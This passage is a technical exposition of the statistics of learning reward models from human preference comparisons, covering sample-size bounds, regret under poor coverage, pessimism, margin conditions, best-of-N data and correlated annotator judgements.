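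Each response has d features. Sun and colleagues point out that the bound depends on d, rather than 2d, because one network scores both responses. A general classifier that took both embeddings as input would have 2d features. With a million comparisons, going from ten features to twenty would raise the classical rate from 0.10 to 0.28.

The theorem requires the network to be sparse, with most weights equal to zero and the rest no larger than 1. Training must also come close to the global minimum of the empirical risk, although Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect training to reach the minimum itself. Standard training does not produce sparse networks, so the theorem does not directly apply to the reward models people use.

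The number of features is a bigger obstacle. Their experiments used embeddings from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model whose internal states have 2,048 coordinates. With β = 1 and d = 2,048, halving the risk would take 2^1,025 times as much data. If reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, the true reward must have structure beyond smoothness. For example, it might depend on only a few directions in the embedding, or the embeddings of real responses might lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

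### Twelve thousand simulated experiments

Sun and colleagues also question whether reward models need the Bradley-Terry loss, since picking the best of several responses requires only knowing their order. They propose training an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning are then used as the reward.

With unlimited data, this ranks responses to the same prompt correctly if they all face the same distribution of opponents, but it doesn't give the right reward differences. Suppose half the responses to a prompt have a reward of 4 and half have a reward of 0. A good response wins 74% of its comparisons against randomly chosen opponents and a bad one wins 26%, so their log-odds differ by 2.1 instead of 4.

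The experiments compared three reward models: a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier network of the same shape and a classifier made of decision trees. The networks had hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. Sun and colleagues generated responses with six language models, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collections. Existing reward models simulated human judges. Each simulated judge picked the better response with probability σ(bs), where s is the difference in the judge's scores and b controls its reliability. Different values of b gave error rates from 5% to 38%, and the number of comparisons ranged from 5,000 to 40,000.

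To evaluate a fitted reward model, they generated 500 responses to each test prompt, selected the one with the highest fitted reward and looked up its score from the simulated judge. They used five random seeds for each design, which made more than 12,000 runs in total.

The classifiers generally found better responses than the Bradley-Terry network, especially when labels were noisy, but the Bradley-Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The classifiers had this general advantage even though the simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Sun and colleagues suggest that a response's overall chance of winning varies less than its chance against a particular opponent, which makes it easier to learn from noisy labels. If they are right, a wrong model can beat a correct one because its statistical error is smaller. However, they used the same training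 settings throughout, so differences in optimisation may also have contributed.

Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when responses to a prompt were similar. In one test, they ranked ten responses to each prompt and compared only the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often brought no improvement, but those trained on comparisons across prompts still helped. When the researchers paired the best response with the worst instead, the advantage of comparing across prompts mostly disappeared.

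The linear theory offers an explanation. A comparison contributes σ′(w·z)zzᵀ to the information about the weights w, where z is the difference between the two responses' features. The factor σ′(w·z) is large when the two rewards are nearly equal, but if they are nearly equal because the responses are nearly identical, z is small and the comparison adds little information. Responses to different prompts can have similar rewards and very different features, so comparing them can add more information.

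Human judges may not be able to provide such data. The simulated judge assigns every response a score, so it can compare an answer about tax law with a poem, but a person may have no stable opinion on which is better. Comparisons across prompts also require the reward model to learn the function c(x), which is irrelevant for choosing among responses to one prompt.

### Networks with more weights than comparisons

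The networks in these experiments had about 2.6 million weights and were trained on at most 40,000 comparisons. Bounds based on the size of the class are of little use here. Even if changing the weights affected rewards no more than in the linear example with R = 4, the bracketing bound on the mean squared error in winning probabilities would be about 1,700, although this error can never exceed 1. A reward model with 7 billion weights would need hundreds of billions of comparisons for the bound to be informative.

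More careful counting may not help, because a network flexible enough to fit almost any set of answers resembles the class that memorises the sample. The largest gap over such a class is large, so any valid bound on it must be large too. A useful guarantee must depend on which network training selects.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the team that developed the exploration method for avoiding exp(R)) analyzes the error in the weights directly and places no restriction on the complexity of the class. For a reward model with p weights, it replaces the feature differences in Λ with differences in the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights. The two are the same for a linear reward, and the bound then reduces to the familiar κ√(p/n).

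Zhu and colleagues had proved an error bound for nonlinear rewards with a term that stays positive even with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues remove that term, so the error goes to zero for a fixed smooth network as the data grow. They also derive a version of the bound that depends on the fitted weights instead of the unknown true ones, so a developer could in principle compute it and collect more comparisons where the data are least informative.

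But the number of weights still matters, because the theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of the new matrix to be positive. The matrix is an average of n rank-one matrices, one for each comparison, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero when there are fewer comparisons than weights. In a transformer, the condition can fail with any amount of data. The value and output matrices of an attention head affect the result only through their product, so some changes to both leave every reward the same, and the matrix has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of such a change.

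The nonlinear version has even stricter requirements. Its bound comes from solving a quadratic inequality, which has a solution only if n exceeds a quantity of order p³κ⁴, unless the second and third derivatives of the reward shrink as the network grows. The true weights must also lie in a ball small enough for the network to be nearly linear there. The analysis avoids covering numbers, but for large networks it needs more data than the number of weights would suggest.

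A simpler way to avoid class complexity is to test the fitted model on comparisons not used in training. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly. With 10,000 held-out comparisons and R = 4, it gives a 95% margin of 0.054, the same as for any fixed reward function, regardless of the number of weights in the network.

Training for a single pass over the data provides a similar guarantee without a separate test set. Let rᵢ be the model just before it is updated on comparison i. The comparison is new to the model, so the loss recorded at that point has expected value L(rᵢ), the model's population risk, given everything that came before. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for such sequences then shows that, again with 10,000 comparisons and probability 95%, the average population risk of the models during training exceeds the average recorded loss by at most 0.049.

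These tests measure the risk but not the excess risk, because nobody knows the risk of the true reward. A held-out log loss of 0.50 could come from a nearly perfect model with noisy judges or a poor model with consistent judges. If the true model had a loss of 0.44, the excess would be 0.06. The root mean square error would then be at most 0.17 in winning probabilities and, for R = 4, at most 2.6 in reward differences. The tests also cannot show how much more accurate the model would become with twice as many comparisons until someone collects them.

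To make such a prediction, one can bound how far training moves the weights. Suppose the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights never has a length above b. The slope of the log loss is at most 1, so the gradient of the loss on any comparison has a length of at most 2b. After T steps of size η, gradient descent has moved the weights by at most 2ηTb, and no reward difference has changed by more than 4ηTb². If the network is nearly linear over that distance, the uniform bound for linear rewards applies with R replaced by 4ηTb². The expected excess log loss, relative to the best model within reach, is then at most

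8ηTb²/√n.

The number of weights does not appear, and stopping earlier makes the bound smaller.

This approach suits direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023. The method applies the log loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is a constant times the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the initial one. The two models are identical at the start, so every reward is zero and the loss on every comparison is 0.693. The rewards after T steps therefore come entirely from the training path, and the reward differences themselves are at most 4ηTb².

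This argument has two limits. First, the comparison is with the best model that training can reach from its starting point, so a short training run lowers the statistical error but may leave the true reward far from any model it can reach. Second, the result can still depend on the number of weights, because the gradient's length b may grow with the size of the network and most developers do not use plain gradient descent. Sun and colleagues, for example, used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step to roughly the same size η whatever the gradient. With p weights, T such steps can cover a distance of about ηT√p.

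## From errors in the reward to wrong rankings and decisions, since 2023

The bounds so far limit the average error over pairs like those that judges compared. But developers use a reward model to rank new responses, or to train a language model to produce responses that earn high rewards. The relevant measure is then the regret, the average amount by which the true reward of the chosen response falls short of the best available. The regret can be large even when the average error is small, because the chosen response may differ from the others in ways that almost no comparison tested.

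### One comparison out of 10,000

Zhu and colleagues show this with four responses to a single prompt. The true weights on their two features are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The data consist of n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. A and B differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives an accurate estimate of its weight. The estimate of the first feature's weight depends on the single comparison of B with C.

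B wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, about 1.4 instead of −1. A then has the highest fitted reward, and choosing it gives a regret of 1. The expected regret is therefore about 0.27 however many times judges compare A with B. Zhu and colleagues give a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof assumes n above 500, but the conclusion also holds for smaller samples.

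The earlier bounds all hold here. At n = 10,000, an error of 2.4 on one comparison adds only 0.024 to the root mean square error over the data.

### Choosing by the worst case

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimism, which judges each response by the lowest reward that the data leave plausible. Keep every weight vector that lies within the error bound of the estimate ŵ. Let v be the difference between a response's features and those of a fixed reference response. The lowest reward relative to the reference is then

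ŵ·v − radius × √(v·Λ⁻¹v),

where the radius is the bound of order κ√(d/n) and Λ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ, as before. The rule chooses the response for which this value is highest.

The proof resembles that of the basic inequality. Write V for a response's true reward relative to the reference and U for its pessimistic value. The regret is

[V(best) − U(best)] + [U(best) − U(chosen)] + [U(chosen) − V(chosen)].

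The middle bracket cannot be positive because the rule maximises U, and the last bracket cannot be positive if the true weights are among those we kept. This leaves only the error at the best response. A developer who instead maximises the fitted reward is also exposed to the error at the chosen response, which may have been chosen because its reward was overestimated.

The regret is thus at most twice the radius times √(v·Λ⁻¹v), where v is the vector from the reference to the best response. The square root is a coverage coefficient. It is small if the compared pairs varied a lot in the direction of v, and infinite if they didn't vary in that direction at all.

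With C as the reference in the example, the coefficient is about 1 for D and about √n for A and B. The √n cancels the shrinking radius, so the penalty on A and B stays at about 700 (with constants set to 1) and the rule never chooses them. It chooses C, with a regret of 0.1, until D's penalty falls below its estimated lead of 0.1. That takes about 50 million comparisons, because the radius contains a worst-case κ of 288. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the second weight would typically exclude zero after about 1,500 comparisons.

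The choice of reference matters more than the constants. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is B's. Relative to B, both C and D have coefficients of about √n, so the rule avoids them. It chooses B, and eventually A, so its regret is at least 1 whichever way the single comparison went, which is worse than maximum likelihood. Pessimism protects against choosing responses that cannot be reliably compared with the reference from the data, so it does harm when the reference is bad and those responses are the good ones.

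When coverage is poor, no method can do much better than the pessimistic rule in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues construct d/3 contexts with three responses each, in which the first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second. Most comparisons are between the second and third responses. If the coverage coefficient is 10, only 2% involve the first. Any method then has regret of at least a constant times the coefficient times √(d/n) for some choice of the true rewards. This matches the pessimistic rule's bound if we treat κ as a constant.

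The rule is hard to apply directly to a neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the penalty used in training InstructGPT as a practical substitute. Its purpose was to keep the trained model close to the original one, and so keep its responses similar to those that labellers had compared. If more comparisons can be collected, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst.

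### Why covering every step is not enough

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to general classes of reward functions. They build a confidence set of the reward functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, then score each policy, or rule for choosing responses or actions, by its worst case in that set. They measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient, which is based on a ratio computed for each candidate reward function in the class. The numerator is the function's average error in the reward difference between the target policy's trajectories and those of a reference distribution. The denominator is its root mean square error in the reward difference over the compared pairs. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios, or zero if they are all negative.

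With N brackets, the regret relative to the target policy is at most a constant times

coefficient × κ√(ln(N/δ)/n).

The target can be any policy, so the data need to cover only one good policy. If the target is the reference distribution, the coefficient is zero, and the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference, provided the true reward is in the confidence set. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the distribution of one side of the comparisons as the reference.

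In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward after each step, the data only need to cover each step of the target policy separately. Zhan and colleagues prove that this is not enough when judges compare whole trajectories. Suppose a trajectory has two steps, with a choice of "up" or "down" at each. Under one possible reward function, each "up" earns 1 and each "down" earns 0. Under the other, these values are reversed.

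| Trajectory | Total if "up" earns 1 | Total if "down" earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| up, up | 2 | 0 |
| up, down | 1 | 1 |
| down, up | 1 | 1 |
| down, down | 0 | 2 |

The data contain only the two mixed trajectories, in equal shares. Each action appears at each step half the time, so the data cover single steps well. But both trajectories are worth 1 in either world, so each wins a comparison with probability 1/2, and no number of comparisons can show which world is the true one. A policy that earns an average of x in one world earns 2 − x in the other, so its regrets in the two worlds add up to 2 and at least one of them is 1 or more.

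Coverage of whole trajectories can be far worse than coverage of steps. Suppose the data were collected by tossing a coin to choose "up" or "down" at each of 20 steps. A policy that always goes up has twice the data's probability of taking each step, but about a million times the data's probability of producing its whole trajectory. Zhan and colleagues state this kind of exponential gap as a proposition, though the example in their proof makes the trajectory ratio infinite. With no restriction on the rewards, the coefficient in the coin-toss example can be as large as 1,024, the square root of the trajectory ratio. If a trajectory's reward is a sum of separate rewards for its steps, the coefficient is only √10, or about 3.2. The coin tosses vary each step's contribution independently, which the two mixed trajectories did not.

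### Near-ties and clear winners

A ranking can be right even when the rewards are inaccurate, because an error reverses the order of two items only if it is larger than the true difference between their rewards, called the margin. With 20 comparisons of two items, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is 0.45 if the margin is 0.2, and 1.7 if it is 4. Yet the estimated order is wrong about a third of the time when the margin is 0.2 and practically never when it is 4.

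A learned reward model can easily misrank two responses with nearly equal true rewards, but the mistake loses little reward when the choice is only between those two. The regret in each context is at most the error in the estimated reward difference between the best response and the chosen one. If the mean squared error in these differences is e, the average regret is at most √e, which is 0.1 when e is 0.01.

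A margin condition improves on this by assuming that near-ties between the best response and its rivals are rare. In Luo and colleagues' work on ReLU networks, the chance of a margin below t is assumed to be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), for some α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the condition places no restriction on the margins. At α = 1/2 the bound is proportional to t, which holds when margins have a bounded density near zero. As α approaches 1, the condition comes close to ruling out margins below some level.

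To use the condition, pick a threshold t. Where the error is below t, the regret is also below t, and it is positive only if the margin is below t. These contexts contribute at most t times the chance of such a margin. Where the error exceeds t, the regret is at most the error, which is at most the squared error divided by t. The total is of order

t^(1/(1−α)) + e/t,

and the best t gives e^(1/(2−α)).

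Luo and colleagues obtain the weaker power 1/(3 − 2α). We get their exponent if we charge every error above t the largest possible regret, which replaces e/t with e/t². Zhan and colleagues assume the same kind of margin condition, and their exponent is weaker still. For e = 0.01 and constants set to 1, the bounds on the regret are:

| α | Chance of a margin below t | Luo and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | Argument above |
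|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrestricted | 0.22 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Proportional to t | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| 0.8 | Proportional to t⁴ | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.022 |
| Near 1 | Almost zero for small t | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If every margin exceeds some fixed gap and the error bound holds for every reward difference, not just on average, the regret is zero once the bound falls below the gap.

Zhan and colleagues' result is for judges who compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. It assumes that each judgement depends on how much reward would follow from an action if all later actions were optimal. This can reduce κ. With 20 steps worth up to 1 each, trajectory rewards can differ by 20 and κ is 485 million. If no single action lowers the achievable reward by more than 2, κ is 9.5. The assumption is demanding because judges must be able to foresee the consequences of optimal play.

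### Connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues combine coverage and margins in one bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that a fitted reward puts in the right order. Take any two reward functions f and g in the class. Their connectivity degree is the smallest possible value of

(mean squared disagreement between f and g on the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt).

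When connectivity is low, two candidates can nearly agree on every comparison in the data and still disagree on the test responses. The mean squared error on random pairs of test responses is at most twice the error on the compared pairs, divided by the connectivity.

For a fixed list of items, the connectivity is the eigenvalue λ₂ from the theory of comparison graphs, multiplied by the number of items. With 20 items, it is 2.1 for the complete graph, 1.05 for the star and 0.026 for the path. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of the feature differences, after rescaling the features to have unit variance over the test responses. In the example with responses A to D, it is 4/n, so collecting more comparisons of A with B lowers the connectivity as fast as it lowers the average error.

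The accuracy bound takes two more steps. A pair keeps its order if its margin is at least k and its error is below k. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of k or more is at most the mean squared error divided by k². Therefore, for every k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − (mean squared error on test pairs)/k².

Suppose margins are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the mean squared error is 0.01. The best choice, k = 0.43, guarantees an accuracy of at least 84%. If the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to the margins, the actual accuracy would be 99%. The guarantee is lower because Markov's inequality allows for errors concentrated on exactly the pairs they can reverse.

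Pukdee and colleagues tested the two factors in simulations with 16 items and a small neural network. They varied how often the rejected responses came from the top or the bottom of the true ranking. Connectivity was 3.3 when rejected responses were uniformly random and fell below 0.04 at both extremes, where accuracy was poor. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, since the measure describes the worst pair of functions in the class and the true reward may be easier to learn. When they chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity, accuracy improved only if margins were large, because with small margins the comparisons were too close to random for higher connectivity to help.

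### A test on four datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for real preference data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and, for each dataset, trained a linear reward head on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four rewards on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, using another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to label the better response. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

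| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two weaker datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, differ in connectivity from the two stronger ones, UltraFeedback and SHP. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, because the weaker two emphasise safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They explain UltraFeedback's lead over SHP by UltraFeedback's larger margins. Judged by margins alone, however, SHP should have done worst of the four.

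With four datasets and two explanatory factors, almost any result could have been explained. PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet its accuracy is no lower. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because its training and test pairs came from the same collection.

The margins in the table are differences in the fitted reward, whereas the theorem concerns the true reward. Doubling all the weights would double these margins without changing any ranking. Llama's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so the ratio of features to comparisons is 0.41. At that ratio, some choice of weights may well rank every training pair correctly, and then the size of the fitted weights depends on when training stops. An average margin of 10 corresponds to a predicted 99.995% chance of winning, which is far too high for a model that gets about a fifth of the pairs wrong.

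The connectivity figures are also hard to interpret. In the version of the definition used for this test, a dataset has a connectivity of 1 with its own distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity with its own test set was 0.0009. The smallest of 4,096 eigenvalues is difficult to estimate. Even if the features were independent and normal, sampling variation in 10,000 training pairs would lower it from 1 to about 0.13. Taken literally, 0.0009 means that the squared error on test pairs could be 1,100 times that on training pairs, so the accuracy bound guarantees nothing here. Connectivity may still be useful for comparing datasets, but four datasets are too few to tell.

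### Comparing the best of several responses

Developers often build comparisons by generating N responses, picking the best and pairing it with one of the others. A larger N produces better winners but not necessarily better data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that it increases margins but reduces connectivity.

They first analyse a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the language model. The fitted reward then converges to the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that a response is the best of N, divided by its probability under the language model. If no single response is very likely, this gives

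r(x, y) = (N − 1) ln q + a constant for each prompt,

where q is the share of the model's responses that are worse than y. The fitted reward has the same order as the true one, but it depends on the true reward only through a response's rank. A small improvement and a large one look the same if equally many responses lie in between.

The fitted rewards of a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median differ by 0.59 when N = 2 and by 8.8 when N = 16. But a larger N leaves fewer comparisons between two responses in the lower half of the ranking. Such a pair can occur only if the best of the N responses is in the lower half, which has probability 2^-N. This is a quarter of the pairs for N = 2 and about one in 65,000 for N = 16, so with N = 16 a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would probably contain no such pair.

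In practice the rejected response comes from the same N candidates, either chosen at random or as the worst of them. The better response then always wins, so without a limit on the rewards the loss has no finite minimiser, as with an undefeated player. Within a bounded convex class, Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the rejected response is random, the mean squared gap between the fitted reward differences and those of the simplified version shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1). When it is the worst candidate, the fitted reward instead approaches the reward for data in which the rejected response is the worst of N fresh draws, and the gap between them shrinks exponentially in N.

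They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the main cost. A budget of 80,000 responses yields 40,000 comparisons with N = 2 but only 5,000 with N = 16. Another option is to change the candidate distribution. The fitted margin between two responses grows with the probability of drawing a candidate that ranks between them, so generating more such candidates helps separate the responses that matter most at test time. Their experiments on synthetic and real data support both recommendations. However, the theory assumes that a judge identifies the best of N in one step and without error. A judge who can only compare two responses at a time needs 15 comparisons to find the best of 16.

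### Reweighting old comparisons

Coverage also changes during training. As the language model improves, its responses become less like those that judges compared. Importance weighting is meant to correct for this change using the existing comparisons. It multiplies the loss on each comparison by the probability of its two responses under the current model, divided by their probability under the model that generated them. The weighted average then has the same expected value as the loss on new comparisons from the current model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama use these weights to retrain the reward model as the language model changes.

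The largest weight, which multiplies their error bound, can be very large for long responses. If the current model makes each token of a 200-token response 2% more likely than the old model did, the whole response is 52 times as likely. For a pair of such responses, the weight is about 2,750. Even moderate weights make the data less informative. If their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, then 10,000 weighted comparisons give about as much information as 180 unweighted ones.

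Weighting cannot make up for missing coverage, because a response that the old model never produced has no comparison to reweight. If the class contains the true reward, weights mainly add noise, since the unweighted estimate already converges to the right reward differences wherever the data can determine them. Weights are more useful when the class is too small to contain the true reward, because they make the best approximation fit the responses that the current model produces.

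### Replacing the log loss

The factor κ appears in these regret bounds because the log loss is flat at lopsided comparisons, so one might choose a loss that stays curved. Alekh Agarwal, Christoph Dann and Teodor Marinov examined the choice of loss, among other decisions, for direct preference optimisation and related methods in their 2025 paper *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*.

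One alternative is a squared loss that fits the reward difference to +1 when the first response wins and to −1 when it loses. Its curvature is constant, so κ does not appear. However, its target is different. For a single pair in which the first response wins with probability p, the loss is smallest at a reward difference of 2p − 1, which cannot exceed 1.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose A beats B by 2 in true reward, B beats C by 2, and D beats C by 5, so D is better than A by 1. If judges compare only these three pairs, the squared loss fits a difference of 0.76 to each of the first two and 0.99 to the third. A then leads C by 1.52 and D leads C by only 0.99, so the fit wrongly ranks A above D, even with unlimited data. The log loss would rank them correctly, although it needs far more comparisons to measure D's lead over C accurately.

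### Faster rates near a reference model

Developers rarely train a language model to maximise the reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model, which is typically the model before this stage of training. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp(r∗(x, y)/β).

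With the penalty, the response probabilities change smoothly as the reward changes from r∗ to r̂, but without it, a tiny error in r̂ can switch the choice from one response to another.

This smoothness makes the loss quadratic in the error. The shortfall in the penalised objective is exactly β times the divergence of the fitted policy from the best one, which is at most

(variance of r̂ − r∗)/(2β).

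The variance is taken over responses to the same prompt, using the largest value among the policies obtained by moving the reward gradually from r∗ to r̂. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their true rewards differ by 1, and β = 1, then an error of 0.2 in the difference causes a loss of 0.0037. An error of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.00095, about a quarter as much.

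Since the squared reward error shrinks like 1/n, so does the shortfall. Heyang Zhao, Chenlu Ye, Quanquan Gu and Tong Zhang proved a result of this kind in their 2024 paper *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Getting within ε of the best penalised objective takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons when ε is small enough, whereas earlier analyses required 1/ε². They also showed that if the reference model covers the responses well enough, collecting comparisons in two stages makes the sample size depend on the coverage coefficient additively rather than multiplicatively.

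With a weak penalty, the faster rate takes effect only at very large sample sizes. The quadratic bound is smaller than the ordinary linear one only when the reward error is below about 2β, which is 0.1 for β = 0.05. For the linear reward with 4,096 features and R = 4, guaranteeing an error that small requires 23 million comparisons, even under the optimistic asymptotic formula. A larger β lets the faster rate take effect with fewer comparisons, but it also keeps the best penalised policy closer to the reference model, and so further from the policy with the highest true reward.

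## Comparisons that are not independent

Most of the bounds so far assume that the comparisons are independent. In real preference data, a labeller may rank nine responses and the developer may convert that ranking into 36 pairs, the same hundred people may do all the labelling, and the developer may choose new pairs after looking at earlier answers. Much of the theory still applies, but the effective sample size, which replaces n in the bounds, is often much smaller than the number of comparisons.

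### Pairs that share a response

Suppose a developer has one quality rating for each of 10,000 responses and compares every response with every other. This gives about 50 million pairs, but an unluckily low rating counts against a response in all 9,999 of its comparisons. Statisticians call an average over all pairs in a sample a U-statistic. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, studied rules that minimise one such average, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order.

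Their basic bound compares the U-statistic with an average over independent pairs. Shuffling the responses and pairing the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on gives 5,000 pairs that are independent because they have no response in common. Averaging the resulting 5,000-pair averages over all possible shuffles gives the average over all 50 million pairs. Since the largest value of an average is at most the average of the largest values, the expected largest sampling gap is no bigger than it would be with 5,000 independent comparisons. The argument works for any loss. For the linear reward with R = 4, the uniform bound on the expected excess log loss becomes 8/√5,000 ≈ 0.11.

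Clémençon and colleagues point out that this bound would be the same if the developer had used only 5,000 disjoint pairs. To show what the other pairs add, they split the error of the U-statistic into an average over responses and a remainder that is usually negligible. The average over responses has a small variance because each term is already an average over all possible opponents.

Near-ties show the benefit of using all pairs. Suppose a rule misranks only pairs whose true quality differs by less than t, and qualities are evenly spread. About a share t of pairs is misranked, and each adds at most t to the excess risk before averaging, so the excess risk is of order t². With disjoint pairs, the variance of the loss difference is of order t, and the excess risk shrinks like n^(−2/3), as for the maximum score estimator. With all pairs, every response has roughly the same small share of misranked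 opponents, so the variance is only of order t² and the excess risk shrinks almost like 1/n. Clémençon and colleagues prove a rate arbitrarily close to 1/n for responses labelled good or bad, provided the chance of a "good" label has a bounded density across responses and the class has a finite VC dimension.

A developer can get most of this precision without using all 50 million pairs. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) covers incomplete U-statistics, which use only some of the pairs, and extends the basic bound to averages over larger groups and several samples. For a fixed rule, choosing a million pairs at random adds noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.0005 to the share of misranked pairs, while the ratings themselves can contribute up to 0.007.

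### Rankings cut into pairs

When a labeller ranks K responses, the resulting K(K − 1)/2 pairs are dependent even if each response appears in only one ranking. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a linear reward to such data under the Plackett-Luce model, in which the labeller picks a response as the best with probability proportional to exp(reward), removes it, and repeats this with the rest until all are ranked. One method maximises the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other, which InstructGPT's developers used, splits the ranking into pairs and minimises the ordinary log loss as if the pairs were independent.

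Splitting a ranking into pairs still gives a consistent estimate. Under Plackett-Luce, the order of any two responses in the ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so each pair's gradient has mean zero at the true weights. Dependence between the pairs changes the variance of the estimate but not that mean. The sandwich formula gives the correct variance if we first add up the gradients within each ranking. This variance is larger than that of the full-likelihood estimate because the pairwise loss doesn't account for the dependence.

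When responses have nearly equal rewards, we can measure the precision lost by splitting by comparing the information per ranking in each direction. This is 3K/(4(K + 1)) for the split estimate and (K − H)/(K − 1) for the full likelihood, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth in separate comparisons, split | Worth, full likelihood | Standard error if pairs are treated as independent |
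|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | Too small by a factor of 1.3 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 | Too small by a factor of 1.8 |

The loss from splitting a ranking into pairs is 6% for four responses and 12.5% for nine, and it never exceeds 25% for any length. The larger danger is that a developer treats the pairs as independent and so overestimates the amount of data. Splitting also requires only that each pair follow the Bradley-Terry model, while the full likelihood requires the whole ranking to follow Plackett-Luce, an assumption that may fail if labellers start by picking out the worst response.

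Zhu and colleagues simulated both methods with K = 4 and K = 9, three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimates converged to the truth. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was larger for K = 9.

Their finite-sample bounds instead favor the split estimate. Its bound is of order κ√(d/n), where n is the number of rankings, and does not depend on K. The bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K², which is 81 for nine responses, and has exp(2R) in place of κ. For R = 4, exp(2R) is 2,981 and κ is 57. Zhu and colleagues attribute the K² factor to a loose analysis.

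### The same annotators again and again

Two judgements by one person tend to err in the same direction, for example because that person likes long answers. Survey statisticians measure the cost of this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard formula,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

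where m is the number of judgements per annotator and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same annotator.

If 100 annotators each label 100 comparisons and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 10,000 comparisons are worth about 1,680 independent ones. Standard errors are 2.4 times as large as those calculated without accounting for the clustering. Splitting the variance into two parts gives the same result. Differences between annotators make up 5% of the variance and average out over only 100 people, while the other 95% averages out over 10,000 judgements.

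More work from the same people barely helps. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of judgements from a single cluster that equals n₀ independent ones:

n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ).

The number of comparisons one annotator must label to match n₀ independent judgements goes to infinity as n₀ approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same annotator. With ρ = 0.05, one annotator can never be worth more than 20 independent judgements, nor 100 annotators more than 2,000. If 1,000 annotators label ten comparisons each, those 10,000 comparisons are worth about 6,900 independent judgements.

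Nobody has directly measured ρ for annotators of preference data, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). The paper also distinguishes correlation from bias. If tiredness shifts the choice probability by 10 percentage points in a fifth of all judgements, the average shifts by 2 points whatever ρ is. Hiring more annotators who are just as tired does not remove this shift.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators judged the same 20 pairs of stories written by language models for each comparison of two models, giving 140 judgements. Votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.030, which by itself raises the variance by only 18%. When the researchers resampled only the pairs, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9% of resamples. But votes from seven people are weak evidence about what other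 people would prefer, and the result was no longer significant once the researchers also allowed for differences between annotators.

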